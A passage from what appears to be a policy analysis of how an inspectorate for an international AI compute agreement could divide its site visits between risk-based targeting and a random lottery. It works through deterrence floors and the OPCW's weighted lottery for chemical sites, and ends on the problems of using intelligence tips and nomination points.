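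**Pools with fixed shares.** The inspectorate sorts sites by a lasting feature such as size and gives each pool a fixed share of the visits, as chemical weapons inspectors do with shares of 85%, 10% and 5%. Suppose there are 40 large sites, 60 medium ones and 100 small ones, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The 20 visits then give inspection probabilities of 25%, 10% and 4%. Every pool gets visits, and an operator can't move a site out of its pool by suppressing a warning sign. But each site's chance falls as its pool grows. With 300 small sites, it would be 1.3% for each. A government could enlarge the pool of small sites by dividing large data centers into several small declared ones. Avenhaus and Kilgour also warn that advance constraints of this kind can waste inspection effort.

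**Compressed scores.** Here the inspectorate shrinks the differences between risk scores before turning them into probabilities. The square-root rule is an example, with inspection probabilities of 33.2% at flagged sites and 7.4% at the others. There is no sharp boundary for operators to exploit if scores vary smoothly. But there is no guaranteed minimum either, because each site's chance depends on everyone else's score. If 60 sites are flagged instead of 20, an unflagged site's chance falls from 7.4% to 4.9%. A site with a score of zero has no chance at all. The inspectorate can fix this by giving every site the floor first and dividing only the remaining visits by score:

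inspection probability = floor + (quota − number of sites × floor) × site's weight ÷ sum of all weights

Any of these minimum chances will fall if the number of listed sites grows but the number of visits doesn't. Six lottery visits give each site a 3% chance of inspection if there are 200 sites, but only 1.5% if there are 400. An agreement meant to guarantee a minimum chance should therefore state the probability and set the number of visits to match.

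### Keeping visited sites in the draw

All four designs are weaker if a site can't be inspected again in the same year. The EU has adopted such a rule for farms, in a package published on 31 December 2025 according to the European Commission's *Commission delivers further CAP simplification* (2026). A European Parliament summary calls it the "once only" principle, under which farmers face at most one official on-the-spot check a year. This is a reasonable way to spare farmers trouble, but if governments copied it for data centers, an operator that had just been inspected would know it could start a violation without facing another inspection that year.

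Keeping visited sites in the draw adds very few visits. To give each site a 3% chance of at least one visit a year, inspectors could hold a monthly draw in which each site has about a 0.25% chance of being picked. They would make an average of 6.1 lottery visits a year, compared with 6 if visited sites were removed from the draw.

A maximum interval between visits is another kind of guarantee. In the United States, the FDA, which regulates food and drugs, must inspect high-risk domestic food facilities at least once every three years and others at least once every five. Applying these intervals to the worked example would require about 43 visits a year, more than twice the quota. A maximum interval ensures that inspectors eventually reach every site, which helps them find a permanently hidden cluster. It is much less useful for catching a training run that lasts a few months, because an operator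 that has just had its routine visit may not expect another for years.

### Splitting 20 visits

The table shows the effect of moving visits from flagged to unflagged sites. The last two columns give the chance that inspectors detect a violation at a given unflagged site.

| Visits to flagged / unflagged sites | Inspection probability, flagged / unflagged | Expected detections a year | Detection at an unflagged site, one year | Over five years |
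|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 100% / 0% | 1.60 | 0% | 0% |
| 14 / 6 | 70% / 3.3% | 1.14 | 2.7% | 13% |
| 10 / 10 | 50% / 5.6% | 0.84 | 4.4% | 20% |
| 6 / 14 | 30% / 7.8% | 0.54 | 6.2% | 27% |
| 2 / 18 | 10% / 10% | 0.23 | 8.0% | 34% |

With 14 visits to flagged sites and 6 to the others, for example, expected detections are 0.8 × (0.70 × 2.0 + 0.033 × 0.9) = 1.14. A violator at an unflagged site faces a yearly chance of detection of 0.8 × 6/180 = 2.7%. The chance of escaping detection for five years is 0.973⁵, or about 87%, so the five-year chance of detection is 13%. The five-year figures apply only to violations that last that long. For a training run that ends within the year, the one-year column applies.

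Moving one visit to the unflagged group lowers expected detections by 0.076 and raises the yearly chance of detection by 0.44 percentage points at each of the 180 sites. This trade-off is the same at every split, so the table alone is not enough to choose the best split.

Moving visits away from flagged sites may lose fewer detections in practice than in this example, where flagged sites are 20 times as likely to be in violation. In a comparison at the US Environmental Protection Agency, a University of Chicago research group found that inspections chosen by a statistical model detected 82% more serious hazardous-waste violators than the agency's usual choices, at no extra cost. *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (Hino, Benami and Brooks, 2018) estimates a much larger gain for water pollution, with more than seven times as many violations detected. SIEPR, a Stanford economic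 policy institute, says the same study shows that the number could double. The smaller figure probably includes limits on how far regulators can move inspections, such as keeping some chance of a visit everywhere. All these gains are relative to existing practice, which already included some targeting, so they don't measure how much better the models are than random selection.

### The floor that deters

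The height of the floor follows from the rule that a government complies once the chance of detection reaches *G* ÷ (*G* + *P*), where *G* is the violation value and *P* the penalty. At that chance, *x*, the expected gain from cheating, *G* × (1 − *x*) − *P* × *x*, is zero. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for arms control. Since a visit detects a violation only some of the time, the floor has to satisfy

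detection probability × floor ≥ *G* ÷ (*G* + *P*)

If *P* is 19 times *G*, the required chance of detection is 1/20, or 5%. With a detection probability of 0.8, the floor is 6.25%. Guaranteeing this floor at 200 sites takes 12.5 visits a year on average and leaves 7.5 for targeting. Flagged sites receive those 7.5 visits plus 1.25 of the floor visits, or 8.75 in all, so their inspection probability is 43.75%. Expected detections are 0.8 × (0.4375 × 2.0 + 0.0625 × 0.9), or about 0.75.

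| Penalty relative to gain | Chance of detection needed | Floor | Visits for the floor | Visits left for targeting | Expected detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | 12.5% | 25 | none, 5 short | – |
| 11.5 times | 8% | 10% | 20 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 19 times | 5% | 6.25% | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 39 times | 2.5% | 3.1% | 6.25 | 13.75 | 1.17 |
| 99 times | 1% | 1.25% | 2.5 | 17.5 | 1.43 |

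The expected detections in the table assume that nobody reacts to the minimum. If the minimum deters some governments, inspectors will find fewer violations because fewer exist.

Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine, so checks deter fare dodging if the chance of being checked is at least the fare divided by the fine. The actual figures roughly met this condition, yet the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before the checks began. A data center operator who gets a few days' notice has a similar advantage. If inspectors ignore this when they estimate the probability of detection, they will set the minimum chance of inspection too low.

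A site needs a higher minimum chance of inspection if a violation there is worth more to the violator. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) studies one violator who can cheat at any one of many sites. To deter the violator completely, the inspector needs enough resources to meet the minimum at every site, because the violator would choose whichever site fell short. Suppose the gain from a violation is 4 at 20 sites and 1 at the other 180, and the penalty is 19 everywhere. The more valuable sites need a minimum of 21.7% and the others 6.25%, which together take 15.6 visits. The equalizing rule, by contrast, can leave the less valuable sites with no visits.

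False alarms also raise the threshold in Avenhaus's model. Suppose one visit in ten to a compliant site raised a false alarm, and this harmed the government as much as a real detection. With a penalty of 19 times the gain, the floor would rise from 6.25% to 7.1%, which is 14.2 visits.

Short violations may require a much higher floor, because the calculation assumes that a visit at any time of year can find the violation. If a forbidden run lasts three months and leaves no trace, a visit on a random date has only a one-in-four chance of coming during the run. The floor would then have to be 25% instead of 6.25%, which takes 50 visits. Reliable logs are therefore very useful, because they allow a visit in November to expose a run that ended in June. Longer violations are easier to deter. If the gain comes only after five years of undetected cheating, a floor of 2.6%, or 5.2 visits a year,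 is enough even with a penalty of 9 times the gain.

### When the quota is too small

With a penalty of 9 times the gain, a yearly floor needs 25 visits and the inspectorate has 20. To see which changes would close the gap, it helps to write the condition for the whole list:

quota × detection probability ≥ number of sites × *G* ÷ (*G* + *P*)

The left side is 20 × 0.8 = 16, and the right side is 200 × 0.1 = 20.

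**Five more visits** would be enough to meet the floor, but would leave none for targeting. If the inspectorate can't recruit enough people for that, it could make shorter visits so that the same staff can make more of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. If half-length visits still found 60% of violations, 40 of them would bring the left side to 24, which is enough. If they found only 20%, the left side would fall to 8. However, the same proposal would limit inspections to the largest clusters, which would give every smaller site a floor of zero.

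A few extra visits that don't reach the threshold may achieve little. In the model by Deutsch and colleagues, the inspector can end up worse off with more resources. As the most attractive sites become better protected, the violator starts to use another site as well, so the inspector is less likely to visit the site where the violation takes place.

**Better detection.** Visits that never missed a violation would bring the left side to exactly 20, but that is unrealistic. Equipment at every site looks more promising. If it caught just 5% of violations, independently of the visits, the floor needed from visits would fall from 12.5% to 6.6%, and the number of visits from 25 to about 13.

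The equipment has to detect the right kind of violation, though. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of the entrances that chips pass through is highly feasible within two years. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting an IAEA practice of checking a facility's design, to make sure nobody builds hidden rooms for undeclared clusters. These measures would catch people moving or hiding chips, but not a forbidden training run on chips that stay in their racks. If inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the operator to switch them off, with continual checks that they stay off. That is far easier to verify, but governments would have to give up a great deal to accept it.

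**Heavier penalties** would lower the floor without using any more inspectors. Raising the penalty from 9 to 11.5 times the gain would let the available visits just cover the floor, and raising it to 19 times would free 7.5 visits for targeting. But deterrence depends on the penalty a government expects to suffer. If it thinks other governments will impose the agreed sanctions only half the time, a penalty of 19 times the gain counts as 9.5, and the floor needs almost 24 visits. Deutsch and colleagues cite an earlier model in which partial inspection could deter violations in theory but might not in practice, because the inspector would probably have to inspect everything unless retaliation was severe.

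Governments could also reduce the number of sites by moving chips into fewer buildings. With 120 sites instead of 200, the 12.5% floor would require 15 visits.

**Covering only some sites.** If none of this is possible, spreading visits evenly may be the worst choice for deterrence. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) gives the example of taxpayers who can each gain $100 by cheating and would pay a $1,000 penalty if caught. If the authorities audit everyone with a 6% probability, the expected penalty is $60, so everyone cheats. If they announce that they will audit only half the taxpayers, chosen by the first letter of their surnames, with a 12% probability, the expected penalty for that half is $120, so all of them comply while the other half still cheats. In the AI example, 20 visits could give 160 sites the full 12.5% floor and leave the other 40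 with no floor.

Unlike taxpayers, who can't easily change their surnames, a government can move a training run to one of the 40 uncovered sites. Lando and Shavell recognize the general problem, and *Focusing Law Enforcement When Offenders Can Choose Location* (Friehe and Miceli, 2014) finds that when offenders can switch locations easily, focusing enforcement can be worthwhile only if offenses do more harm in some places than in others. An inspectorate could therefore leave out sites with too few chips for a violation there to matter much, but it should not leave out 40 sites that are as useful to a violator as the rest.

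Checks that stay in one place can quickly stop working, as a field experiment in Rajasthan, India, shows. Police either kept their drunk-driving checkpoints at the best location or rotated them among three locations. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* reports that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. The study also found clear evidence that drivers learned where the checkpoints were. Moving a computing job is harder than taking another road, but a government with spare chips at several sites could similarly move jobs away from the sites that inspectors usually visit.

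Rotation can also mean inspecting intensely at some times and little at others. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that random crackdowns can be part of the best policing strategy, and find supporting evidence in Belgian traffic data. An inspectorate could draw a new group of 160 sites each year and announce it. This might work against violations that take years, because the site would usually be drawn before the violation was complete. But a site could finish a run of a few months during a single year outside the group.

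### Choosing and testing the split

An inspectorate could choose its split as follows:

1. Estimate the gain and the penalty for each kind of site, as a range rather than a single number. Estimate the detection probability from exercises in which a cooperating operator hides a mock violation.
2. Calculate the floor for each kind of site and add up the visits. Allow some margin, because exactly at the threshold a government is indifferent between cheating and complying.
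3. If the quota covers the floor, reserve those visits and use the rest for targeting. If it doesn't, look for better detection, heavier penalties or more visits. A small random share is still worth keeping for discovery and measurement, but nobody should count on it to deter.
4. Compare several splits under different assumptions about how many violators adapt, how accurate the scores are and how large the penalty is.
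5. Publish the floor and the drawing method, and recalculate the number of visits whenever the list changes.

The comparison should include undetected violations as well as detected ones, because deterrence reduces both. In the next table, the penalty is 19 times the gain, so an adaptive violator at a flagged site moves to an unflagged one if the chance of detection there is below 5%, and otherwise complies. The 0.9 expected violations already at unflagged sites stay there.

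| Visits to flagged / unflagged sites | Undetected violations a year if no violators at flagged sites adapt | If half adapt | If all adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 14 / 6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 / 10 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 8.75 / 11.25 (6.25% floor) | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 / 18 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Visiting only flagged sites is clearly best if no violators adapt. Once about 30% of the violators at flagged sites adapt, the 6.25% minimum chance of inspection leaves fewer undetected violations. If the comparison counts only expected detections and ignores deterrence, about 85% must adapt before targeting loses its advantage.

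If half of the violators adapt, the even split of 10 and 10 gives the worst result in the table, because it takes ten visits away from flagged sites and still falls just short of deterring anyone. In practice, deterrence would set in less abruptly. Governments differ in what they would gain and what they fear, so each additional visit might deter a few more of them.

The result depends heavily on the penalty. If the penalty is only 9 times the gain, the 6.25% floor deters nobody. With half of the violators adapting, the floor would then leave 2.5 undetected violations a year instead of 1.5, while visiting only flagged sites would leave 2.1. The floor sacrifices fewer detections when the risk scores are inaccurate. If flagged sites are only twice as likely to be in violation and nobody adapts, it lowers expected detections from 0.42 to 0.30, a loss of 0.12 instead of 0.86. An inspectorate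 that trusts its estimate of the penalty more than its risk scores therefore has good reason to adopt the full floor. If it trusts the scores more, it should keep the random share small and send most of its visits to flagged sites.

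## How chemical weapons inspectors combine targeting with a lottery

Chemical weapons inspectors have chosen sites by weighted lottery since 2000. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The largest group of industrial sites it inspects is "other chemical production facilities". These make organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists of dangerous substances, but the same equipment could make ingredients for weapons. OPCW (2025) counted 4,441 such sites open to inspection in 80 countries at the end of 2024. The OPCW inspected 137 of them that year, or about 3%.

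### From equal chances for countries to weighted chances for sites

The treaty requires OPCW to select these sites at random, but with weights. The weights should reflect a fair geographic distribution, what OPCW knows about each site, and proposals from member governments. Governments have never agreed on how to use the proposals, so every method so far has officially been temporary.

In 2007, the OPCW announced that it would replace its two-step draw, which gave every country an equal chance of selection. From 2008 to 2011, it used a single draw among sites, so a country could expect more visits if it had more sites or more relevant ones.

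Member governments still wanted more visits to go to the most relevant sites. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) kept the 2007 formula but changed the pool of sites it applied to. Until then, all sites that had never been inspected were in one pool. Since January 2012, OPCW has divided them into three pools by relevance score, and it draws most of its visits from the pool with the highest scores.

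### The relevance score

OPCW calls the score A15. It is the product of five factors:

A15 = *N*<sup>1.5</sup> × *M* × *G* × *P* × *A*

| Factor | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Plants on the site that make the relevant chemicals | Their number |
| *M* | Yearly production | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, 1 for less or more |
| *G* | Type of product | 1, 3 or 7 |
| *P* | Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if at least one plant makes them, otherwise 1 |
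| *A* | Time since the last inspection | Years divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1 |

A never-inspected site scores 1 if it has one plant, produces 500 tonnes, is in the lowest product group and has no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine chemicals. A never-inspected site with four plants, 5,000 tonnes of production, the highest product group and some of those chemicals scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 1,176. If inspectors had visited the second site two years earlier, its score would be 235.

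The largest producers get a lower *M* than medium-sized ones, presumably because the OPCW thinks a site that makes a bulk product in huge quantities is harder to convert. The OPCW based the values of *G* on what its inspectors had seen on earlier visits.

The five factors describe how useful a site could be to someone making chemical weapons, not how suspicious it is, so A15 is closer to a violation value than to a risk score. Because A15 uses only the countries' own declarations and OPCW's record of visits, a rival government can't raise a site's score with a false tip. But a government can lower its own site's score by declaring less. Leaving out one of two plants, for example, reduces the score by almost two-thirds. An inspector who visited would probably notice the second plant, but the lower score makes a visit less likely.

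### Three pools, and a fourth for repeat visits

OPCW takes the sites in each country that have never been inspected, ranks them by A15 score and splits them into thirds. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites that have already been inspected go into pool D.

The OPCW first sets aside some visits for pool D. This share was 5% from 2005 to 2011. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay and Forman, 2015) gives it as 20% for 2015. Of the remaining visits, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. With 20% set aside, pool A gets 68% of all visits, pool B 8% and pool C 4%.

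OPCW chose these shares to balance targeting against deterrence. Since the three pools are about the same size, an average site in pool A is 17 times as likely to get a visit as one in pool C. In 2015, OPCW planned 169 visits, about 7 of them to pool C. If that pool contained 1,000 sites, each had only a 0.7% chance of a visit that year.

OPCW divides each country's sites into thirds separately, so a site's pool depends on the other sites in its country. A site with a score of 20 may be in pool A in one country and pool C in another. Rounding also matters when a country has few uninspected sites. OPCW rounds the size of pool A to the nearest whole number and the size of pool B up, so a country's only uninspected site always goes into pool B, even if it scores 1,176.

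### How the formula sets each site's chance

Within a pool, OPCW calculates two kinds of points for each country:

geographic points = 1 + ½ × √(number of the country's sites in the pool)

technical points = 1 + ½ × √(sum of those sites' scores)

A country's geographic share is its geographic points divided by those of all countries in the pool, and its technical share works the same way. The country divides its geographic share equally among its sites and its technical share in proportion to their scores. The chance that a given draw picks a particular site is the average of the two results:

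chance = ½ × (geographic share ÷ number of sites + technical share × site's score ÷ sum of scores)

Suppose pool A contains only two countries. The smaller one has four sites, with scores of 49, 7, 7 and 1, which add up to 64. The larger one has 16 sites that each score 49, for a total of 784.

The smaller country has 1 + ½ × √4 = 2 geographic points and the larger has 1 + ½ × √16 = 3, so their geographic shares are 40% and 60%. Their technical points are 1 + ½ × √64 = 5 and 1 + ½ × √784 = 15, so their technical shares are 25% and 75%. Each country's chance of receiving the visit is the average of its two shares, which is 32.5% for the smaller country and 67.5% for the larger.

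| Site | Score | Geographic part | Technical part | Chance in one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller country, top site | 49 | 10% | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Smaller country, each middle site | 7 | 10% | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| Smaller country, bottom site | 1 | 10% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Larger country, each site | 49 | 3.75% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

In the smaller country, the top site scores 49 times as high as the bottom one but is only 2.8 times as likely to get the visit. Even the smaller country's bottom site, with a score of 1, is more likely to get the visit than any of the larger country's sites, which all score 49.

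### Results for 2022

OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) examines the selection for 2022. OPCW had budgeted 110 visits for that year, but it analyzed a selection of 162 sites to make the results comparable with those for 2021.

Sites with scores of 100 or more, which OPCW treats as highly relevant, made up 22% of all inspectable sites but 40% of those selected. A highly relevant site was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be selected as any other. This targeting was weaker than OPCW had planned, since in 2011 it expected 54% of visits to go to highly relevant sites.

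Within pool A, the score did not help at all:

| Score | Share of pool A sites, 2022 | Share of inspections in pool A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 99 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

By these figures, a site scoring below 10 was about 1.6 times as likely to be selected as one scoring 100 or more. The pattern was nearly the same in 2021, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

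The formula can produce this result as it does in the two-country example. Half of each site's chance does not depend on its score. The other half depends on the country's total score, but only through a square root, so in the example a country with 12 times the total gets only three times the technical points. A high score therefore mainly raises a site's chance relative to other sites in its own country. Low-scoring sites in pool A probably come mostly from countries with few uninspected sites, where even a low score can be in the top third. Both square roots favor such countries.

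Nearly all the targeting comes from the pools. To make the score matter more, the OPCW could rank the sites of all countries together or give the technical share more weight than the geographic one. Either change would probably lead to more visits to a few countries with large chemical industries.

The OPCW also aims to spread inspections geographically. Under its guidelines, at least 50%, and preferably 60%, of countries with inspectable industrial sites should receive a visit each year. The 2022 plan covered 42 of 79 such countries, or 53%.

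### Limits on visits to one country

No site can receive more than two visits a year. The number of visits to a country's other chemical production facilities, together with those to one category of listed chemicals, can't exceed the lower of these two figures:

- 3 plus 5% of the country's sites in these categories
- 20

A country with 100 sites can receive at most 8 visits a year, and any country with 340 or more can receive at most 20. When a country reaches its limit, OPCW gives the surplus visits to other countries in the order of the draw. In the 2022 plan, the number of sites drawn in each country followed its number of inspectable sites almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.98. After OPCW applied the limits, the correlation fell to 0.89.

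The limits leave the largest countries with the lowest coverage. In 2022, four countries had between 50 and 350 sites each in pool A. Since each pool holds a third of the sites, a country with 350 would have about 1,050 uninspected sites. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need more than 50 years to visit them all. The government could work this out from the treaty, and after its last permitted visit of the year, it would know that the lottery could not select its other sites until January.

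### Running out of uninspected sites

The OPCW's guidelines give priority to sites that have never been inspected, but many countries have almost none left. By 2022, about three-quarters of the 79 countries had few or none, and the OPCW expected another 15 to reach that point within a few years. After that, only four or five countries would have many uninspected sites.

The method will then be hard to apply. If the OPCW reserved 80% of 137 visits for uninspected sites, it would have to place about 110 visits in those four or five countries, which could accept at most 100 between them. More visits will have to go to pool D, where the OPCW does not separate sites into high, middle and low relevance.

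The OPCW changed the method in 2019, partly because some governments complained about repeat visits to the same sites. The changes made recently inspected sites less likely to be selected again, though they still could be. From 2020 onward, the average gap between repeat visits to a site was significantly longer. The number of countries with planned visits fell steadily from 2016 to 2019, then rose to 46 in 2020. Spacing out visits helps inspectors reach more places, but like the EU's "once only" rule for farms, it makes cheating safer at recently inspected sites.

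A 2014 rule gives a similar advantage to sites that handle several kinds of chemicals. If inspectors have visited such a site under another part of the treaty, the OPCW treats it as previously inspected for this lottery too. The OPCW still used that rule for the 2024 inspections.

The March 2023 report appears to be the latest public assessment of the method. Governments discussed the method's performance again in 2024. OPCW's list of documents from January to March 2026 shows no new assessment and no replacement for the method, though the list has some gaps.

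The number of inspections has largely recovered from the pandemic. OPCW made 241 industrial inspections of all kinds each year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 in both 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024. OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025) reports 94 inspections of other chemical production facilities in 2022, 128 in 2023 and 130 in 2024. The annual report gives 137 for 2024, apparently because the two documents classify seven inspections differently. Both give the same total of 200.

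### A test of the geographic formula

Sengupta and Hassan tested how a country's chance of selection should depend on its number of sites. They measured success by the expected number of countries in which inspectors find at least one violation. They preferred this to the number of violations because a single discovery would justify closer inspection of the whole country.

They used the actual numbers of sites in 77 countries at the end of 2006 and considered only the geographic part of the formula. The table shows their results, assuming each visit has a 1% chance of finding a violation.

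| Rule for a country's chance | Countries caught, 100 visits | Countries caught, 150 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all countries (2002–2007) | 0.949 | 1.342 |
| 1 + ½ × √(number of sites) (since 2008) | 0.978 | 1.433 |
| Best possible rule | 0.982 | 1.446 |

The formula OPCW has used since 2008 comes within 1% of the best possible result, and giving every country an equal chance does worst. The differences are small and come from the limits on visits per country. Without limits, equal chances would be best by this measure, because spreading visits over more countries avoids finding a second violation in the same one. With limits, equal chances waste visits on small countries that can accept only three a year. The best rule also stops favoring larger countries at 340 sites, exactly where the limit reaches 20 visits a year.

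The model drops visits above a country's limit, but the OPCW gives them to other countries. The real advantage of its formula over equal chances is therefore probably smaller than in the table.

Sengupta and Hassan also assume that a visit is equally likely to find a violation at every site in every country. Their result therefore supports the square root for dividing visits under these limits, but it can't show whether the formula would deter a government that looks for the sites least likely to be inspected.

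### What 521 visits without a violation can show

According to Sengupta and Hassan, the OPCW made 521 inspections of these sites, then numbering more than 4,560, between April 2000 and December 2007 and found no violations.

If the visits had been a uniform random sample, this record would show with 95% confidence that a visit had less than a 0.6% chance of finding a violation. The number of sites that could have been in violation depends on how often inspectors detect violations. If they detect 80%, up to 0.7% of sites could have been in violation, or about 33 of the 4,560. If they detect only 10%, the figure rises to about 260. Nobody has published a measured detection probability for these visits. Inspectors rarely take and analyze chemical samples, which is the most direct test. They did so in only 6 of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024.

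For most of that period, countries also had equal chances of selection, however many sites they had. Each site in a country with many sites was therefore less likely to be inspected, so the clean record is weakest as evidence about those countries.

It can't show that the inspections deterred anyone either. Inspectors made about 67 visits a year on average, covering 1.5% of the sites. Even if an inspection had a 0.8 probability of detecting a violation, a violator would have had only about a 1.2% chance of being caught each year. By the earlier threshold, that is enough to deter only if the penalty is more than 80 times the gain. The penalty may be that large for chemical weapons, but perhaps few governments wanted to misuse such sites anyway, or those that did preferred undeclared ones.

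Besides finding violations, inspections can reveal gaps and errors in countries' declarations. In 2024, OPCW inspectors recorded no unresolved doubts about compliance in the 200 industrial inspections, but after 108 of them they recommended that the country add information to its declaration. Errors in declarations also led to three visits to sites that turned out not to be open to inspection. The lottery depends on these declarations, so correcting them improves later draws.

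### What could carry over to AI data centers

An AI agreement could copy the OPCW by scoring sites on what they are capable of. The score would use the number of chips, their type and how they are connected, all taken from the register, as the OPCW takes its factors from declarations. A rival would find it hard to manipulate such a score. Governments might accept it more easily than a score that uses secret intelligence, and the inspectorate could publish the whole formula. The inspectorate would still need some independent check on the register, since an operator could lower its score by declaring fewer chips.

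Pools with fixed shares would also work, but inspectors should probably rank all data centers together rather than within each country. Otherwise, a country with only three sites would have one in each pool, and its smallest site might compete with another country's largest. The geographic formula has a similar problem. If one country had 100 data centers and another had one, the single site would receive 25 times as much of the geographic share as each of the 100. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for keeping many governments involved, but it would shift visits away from the countries with most of the computing power.

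A limit on visits per country like the OPCW's would seriously hinder deterrence. Under that rule, a government with 60 of the 200 sites in the worked example could receive at most six visits a year, so its sites would have an average inspection probability of 10%. If the penalty is 9 times the gain, deterrence requires a floor of 12.5%, or 7.5 visits a year across those 60 sites. Inspectors could not meet that floor even if they had hundreds of unused visits.

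There are thousands of chemical sites but probably far fewer large data centers. If every data center held at least 10,000 chips, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would fill at most about 2,000 sites. At 100,000 chips each, they would fill about 200. An agreement that covered every cluster of more than 16 chips would include many more sites, but one limited to large sites could set a far higher minimum chance of inspection for each site than the OPCW does.

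Data center visits would probably take more work than OPCW visits, though. The OPCW's 137 visits in 2024 took 1,141 inspector-days, or about eight each. The same effort would allow 20 data center visits of 57 inspector-days each, which might be closer to what a serious search for a hidden training run requires. Inspectors would also run out of uninspected sites sooner. If 16 of the 20 yearly visits went to new sites, they would visit all 200 in less than 13 years, so the agreement should include a rule for repeat visits from the start.

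The OPCW cuts a site's score by 90% in the year after a visit, and the score takes ten years to recover fully. This slow recovery may be reasonable if turning a chemical site to weapons production means changing its equipment. A data center can switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run by loading different software, so its score should recover within months.

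## Using intelligence tips without losing the consent of inspected states

The OPCW's score for chemical sites leaves out intelligence, so no government can use the score to accuse another. This makes the score easier to accept, but it also excludes what may be the best evidence of a violation. Chemical and nuclear inspectorates have both looked for ways to use information from member governments in routine inspections, and both efforts led to years of argument. Doing this under an AI agreement would probably be harder, because the United States and China would be both the main sources of tips and their main targets.

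### What tips offer and what they risk

An inspectorate that relies on declarations sees only what governments choose to declare. The IAEA relied mainly on declarations until the early 1990s. *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013) links that focus to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Scher and colleagues point out that intelligence from member governments has since helped the agency investigate undeclared uranium enrichment in Iran and plutonium production in North Korea. Governments will also collect intelligence whatever an agreement says. If inspectors can't follow it up, a government that suspects its rival has no neutral way to check its suspicion.

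But tips can be false. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents governments had given it about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. An intelligence agency can pass on a forgery in good faith. A government can also plant one to draw visits away from its own sites, cast public suspicion on a rival, or get inspectors into a building it is curious about.

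In the last case, the accuser benefits only if it learns what the inspectors saw. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make that easy, because its technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, unfiltered. Inspectors are supposed to report only what is relevant to the agreement, but any military or commercial secret they did write down would reach both governments.

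Suspicions of this kind are hard to dispel. Iran has complained that an Israeli strike hit the one laboratory room the IAEA had helped equip. The advocacy group NIAC's *Iran Formally Ends Cairo Agreement After IAEA Resolution Presses Iran for Transparency* notes that Israel could also have learned about the room from informants or by hacking. An inspected government can't easily tell where such information came from, and suspicion alone may make it cooperate less.

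The accused government often can't see the evidence either, because intelligence agencies usually share information on condthat the recipient does not pass it on without permission. Read literally, the draft treaty's clause giving everything to both governments would deliver an American tip about China to China. The draft separately protects whistleblowers' identities, but without a clear exception for tips, both governments would probably withhold their best ones.

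Inspectors can lose access by acting on a tip, even a correct one. In 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea, partly because of intelligence it had received. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The dispute over nomination points

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, proposals by member governments should be one of the weights in the lottery that decides which "other chemical production facilities" to inspect, on a basis that members still had to agree on. The main idea was that governments would give "nomination points" to sites they wanted inspected, and sites with more points would be more likely to be drawn.

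Sengupta and Hassan describe three versions:

- In March 2004 the United States and Switzerland proposed a draw in two steps, with nomination points affecting a site's chance.
- In May 2005 Johan Verboom, the Dutch diplomat who was leading the talks, proposed a single draw among all sites. A site's chance would be the average of three equal parts, for geography, technical score and nominations.
- On May 22, 2007, the facilitator of the talks kept this average but suggested new formulas for geography and the technical score.

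Three days later, the OPCW's Director-General announced the method that took effect in 2008. It had the same two new formulas but left out the third part, nominations. When the OPCW revised the method in 2011, members still had not agreed on how to use nominations, and it left them out again.

In all three versions, a nomination counts without supporting evidence, so governments don't have to reveal their sources. An inspected country also can't tell whether a visit came from a nomination or from random selection. The disadvantage is that a hostile nomination counts as much as an honest one.

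To estimate roughly how much influence governments would have had, suppose 180 members each had the same number of points and one gave all its points to a single site. The site would receive 1/180 of all points. Since nominations make up a third of a site's chance of selection, this would add about 0.19 percentage points to its chance in each draw. Over 100 draws, the nomination alone would give the site about a 17% chance of a visit, compared with about 2% for the average site. Ten governments acting together could raise that 17% to 85%.

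In an agreement with only two members, such as the US and China, each would control half the nomination points. A government that gave all its points to one site would add a one-in-six chance of a visit there in every draw, or about a 97% chance of at least one visit over 20 draws. The points would therefore be close to a right to choose the site. It would be simpler to let each government assign two of the 20 visits as it likes, without giving reasons. A government that wasted a visit on a false suspicion would then use up its own allowance, and it could not direct the other 16 visits.

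### The IAEA's state-level concept

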